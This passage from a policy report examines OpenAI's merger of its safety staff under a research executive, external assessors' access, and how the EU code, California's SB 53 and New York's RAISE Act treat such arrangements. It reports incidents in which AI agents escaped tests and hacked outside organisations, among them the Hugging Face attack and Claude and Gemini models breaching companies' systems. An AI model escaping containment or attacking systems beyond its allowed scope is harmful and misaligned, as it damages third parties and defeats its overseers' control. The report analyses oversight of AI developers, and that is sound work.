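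OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards for embedded assessments and said it expected to deepen the relationships over time. A spokesperson told NPR that assessors could also ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Even if that is true, it is less access than Altman had promised two months earlier.

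By 4 December Apollo was complaining publicly about its access. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had planned to study training, testing and internal use. The disagreement may stem partly from OpenAI considering itself committed only to the first of the project's two stages. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive answer.

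Apollo's complaint shows that Apollo can use its right to speak about restrictions, but also that OpenAI still decides how much an assessor sees. If Apollo's four months began in mid-November, its work will run until about mid-March 2027. Transluce's six weeks should end in January. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

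## What the law requires and how other laboratories assign responsibility

Unlike Apollo Research and the other outside assessors, a regulator does not need OpenAI's consent. Even so, none of the three main sets of rules for frontier AI, in the European Union, California and New York, forbids a company from putting its safety staff under a research executive. The EU's voluntary code comes closest, recommending that the executive who monitors the most serious risks should not also run research.

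### Who should hold which job under the EU code

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large cyberattacks or people losing control of a model. Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice with the details, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. A company can show that it complies by signing and following the code, or by other means. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as signatories.

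The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) divides responsibility for systemic risk into four jobs. The table shows who the code recommends for each job and who likely holds it at OpenAI, which is mostly inferred from job titles.

| Job | Recommended holder | Likely holder at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Overseeing risk management | A board committee or independent body | The board of OpenAI Ireland, for EU purposes |
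| Managing the risks | Executives who run research or products | Mark Chen, and perhaps Mia Glaese |
| Supporting and monitoring that work, including risk assessments | An executive who does not run research or products | Unknown |
| Assuring the board that the system works | A head of internal audit or similar | Unknown |

Research managers are responsible for the risks they create, and someone outside research checks how they handle those risks, as in Jonas Schuett's three lines of defence.

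The merger matters most for the third job. Saachi Jain's staff do much of the risk assessment. Glaese is a poor fit for the monitoring role because her post covers research as well as safety. Jain might qualify if she runs no research herself, but the code requires a member of executive management, and she reports to a vice president. She would also monitor her own manager's work. The code stops one person from holding both jobs but has no explicit rule against the holder of one reporting to the holder of the other.

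OpenAI may have given the monitoring role to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer. Even if nobody fits the description, the company is not necessarily breaking the code. A company that follows all four recommendations is treated as meeting this part of the code, but one that doesn't can still argue that its own division of responsibility suits its structure. The merger may therefore have removed an easy way for OpenAI to show compliance. If Johannes Heidecke already reported to a research executive, OpenAI may not have had that option before the merger either.

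### Resources and risk culture

Under the code, boards must monitor whether the people with these four jobs have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Superalignment's reported shortage of computing power suggests that this is a useful addition to a rule about job titles. But the code sets no minimum, and a regulator would have to show that the resources were too small for the risk.

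Signatories also promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The code's examples include giving risk assessors enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking, finding in anonymous surveys that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and not retaliating against people who publish information about systemic risks or give it to the authorities.

These examples would be hard to apply to OpenAI's dismissals in October. Tomek Korbak had been talking to METR, which is not a public authority, and OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting called existing whistleblower protection limited and recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

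### Did OpenAI have to tell the AI Office about the merger?

Each signatory must write a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it allocates responsibility for systemic risk. It must keep the description up to date and explain any changes in a changelog. The public cannot see the framework, but the signatory must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving an update.

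OpenAI published a summary of its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, about six weeks before the merger became public (OpenAI, 2026). The summary's section on responsibility names two legal entities and gives oversight in the EU to the board of OpenAI Ireland. It names no executive and describes no reporting line, so the merger did not make it inaccurate. If the full version names the people in charge of risk, OpenAI should have updated it and sent it to the AI Office. The company did not need permission to merge the teams in either case.

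Signatories must also review their frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to think the framework is inadequate or that they are not following it. A new reporting line might not be enough to require an early review. The Hugging Face attack is a much clearer reason for one, because serious incidents are among the code's examples.

### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI

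The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to models, and ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. For companies that signed the code, the Commission has said it will focus on whether they follow it.

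The Commission has few people to do this. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement was about to begin (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit alone.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used. None of these directly concerns who manages the safety staff, although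 questions about monitoring could lead there.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. But a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced a formal case against OpenAI or found that the company broke the law.

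Any case would face a dispute over whether the AI Act covers tests. The Act exempts research, and the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for sale. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", centred on the point when a product goes on the market. The Commission holds that the duty to manage systemic risk starts with a model's large pre-training run and lasts until the model is retired. Bloomberg's sources suggested a narrower argument, that the attack could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

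A missed report may be easier to prove. Soares writes that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had failed to file a required report about a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Under the code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. OpenAI says that on 20 July it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, so the first report would have been due by 25 July.

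Because this deadline starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, a company whose teams fail to pass on warnings can report long after the incident and still meet it. Regulators may have to decide whether a company "knows" something when only one of its teams does, as with the agents' message board at OpenAI.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it.

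The framework must cover ten subjects, including "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries out the rest. The text that the California Legislature passed does not specify what those practices should be. A company could promise an independent safety chief with a veto, or simply write that it has suitable governance in place.

If a company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI uses the same Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU, and the merger did not require it to change the wording about responsibility, so it probably had nothing to publish or justify. Automated tracking by ConductAtlas (2026) found no new framework text on OpenAI's web page between 21 July and 11 August. However, the tracking seems to have followed the announcement page, so it could have missed a change in the document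 itself.

This gives companies a reason to be vague. A company that had promised its head of safety a direct line to the chief executive would have had to explain publicly why it was ending the arrangement. OpenAI had made no such promise in the framework, so it could reorganise without explaining the change publicly.

SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation if a company breaks its own published framework or makes a misleading statement about following it. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations inform the company's written justification for accepting a risk. If managers stopped asking for those recommendations, OpenAI might break the law even if its reporting lines stayed the same.

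The EU's maximum fine is much larger. At 3% of yearly sales, it would be $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion, which is 600 times California's maximum penalty.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks when they report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority to address it. Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. These options matter more after the merger because testers who distrust the chain of managers from Jain to Glaese can use them instead. But the law doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR as recipients of protected reports, and lawmakers removed contractors from the protection, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

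Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. These summaries might have covered the internal model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, but only if OpenAI had assessed it for such risks.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act did not apply to the merger because it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the act now uses California's $500 million revenue threshold and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

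Large developers will have to publish frameworks and follow them, as in California. The biggest difference for safety staff may be the regulator. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The department supervises banks and insurers, so it is used to examining how companies manage risk and could eventually ask for more detail about governance than California does. A similar reorganisation in 2027 might therefore get more scrutiny, but that depends on rules the office has not written yet.

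### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's main competitors also give senior researchers a large role in safety decisions. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the companies' policies with the EU code, using Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 14 May 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 22 September 2025. Both companies may have changed their arrangements since then.

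Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer was in charge of making the policy work. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder and the company's chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. He presumably answered to the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Kaplan and Amodei made the final decision on whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and whether Anthropic could release it. Staff could report suspected violations to the officer anonymously, and a complaint about the officer could go to the board.

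On this evidence, Anthropic integrated safety with research at least as closely as OpenAI did in July 2026. Kaplan would have been as poor a fit as Glaese for the EU code's monitoring role. But Anthropic's policy gave its officer a formal part in approving releases, which OpenAI's head of safety systems does not have.

Google DeepMind relies more on committees. Under its framework, when a model reaches a warning threshold, the plan for dealing with the risk goes to bodies such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. In 2025, Shane Legg, a cofounder and the company's chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, so someone outside research had a senior role. Committees make it harder to tell who, if anyone, could stop a release alone. At all three companies, California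 law protects covered employees who raise concerns.

These documents show little about what happens when somebody objects. An officer who can block a release may never do so, and a chief executive may always follow a trusted adviser who has no vote. Policies are also written for the decisions that companies expect to face, and may not cover others. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue, a decision that did not require a vote by any of the bodies in the company's framework.

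The incidents of 2026 are no better for ranking the three structures. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, after guessing login details it treated as part of the exercise. All three companies had such failures despite their different arrangements, which suggests the reporting line was not the main cause. But the companies ran different tests and found their own incidents, so a company with better monitoring might report more.

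Records of actual disagreements, such as how often safety staff asked for a delay and how often they got one, would be much better evidence. The EU code requires signatories to keep records of key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. The Commission could therefore find out whether anyone at OpenAI objected to a launch and was overruled, even if this never becomes public.
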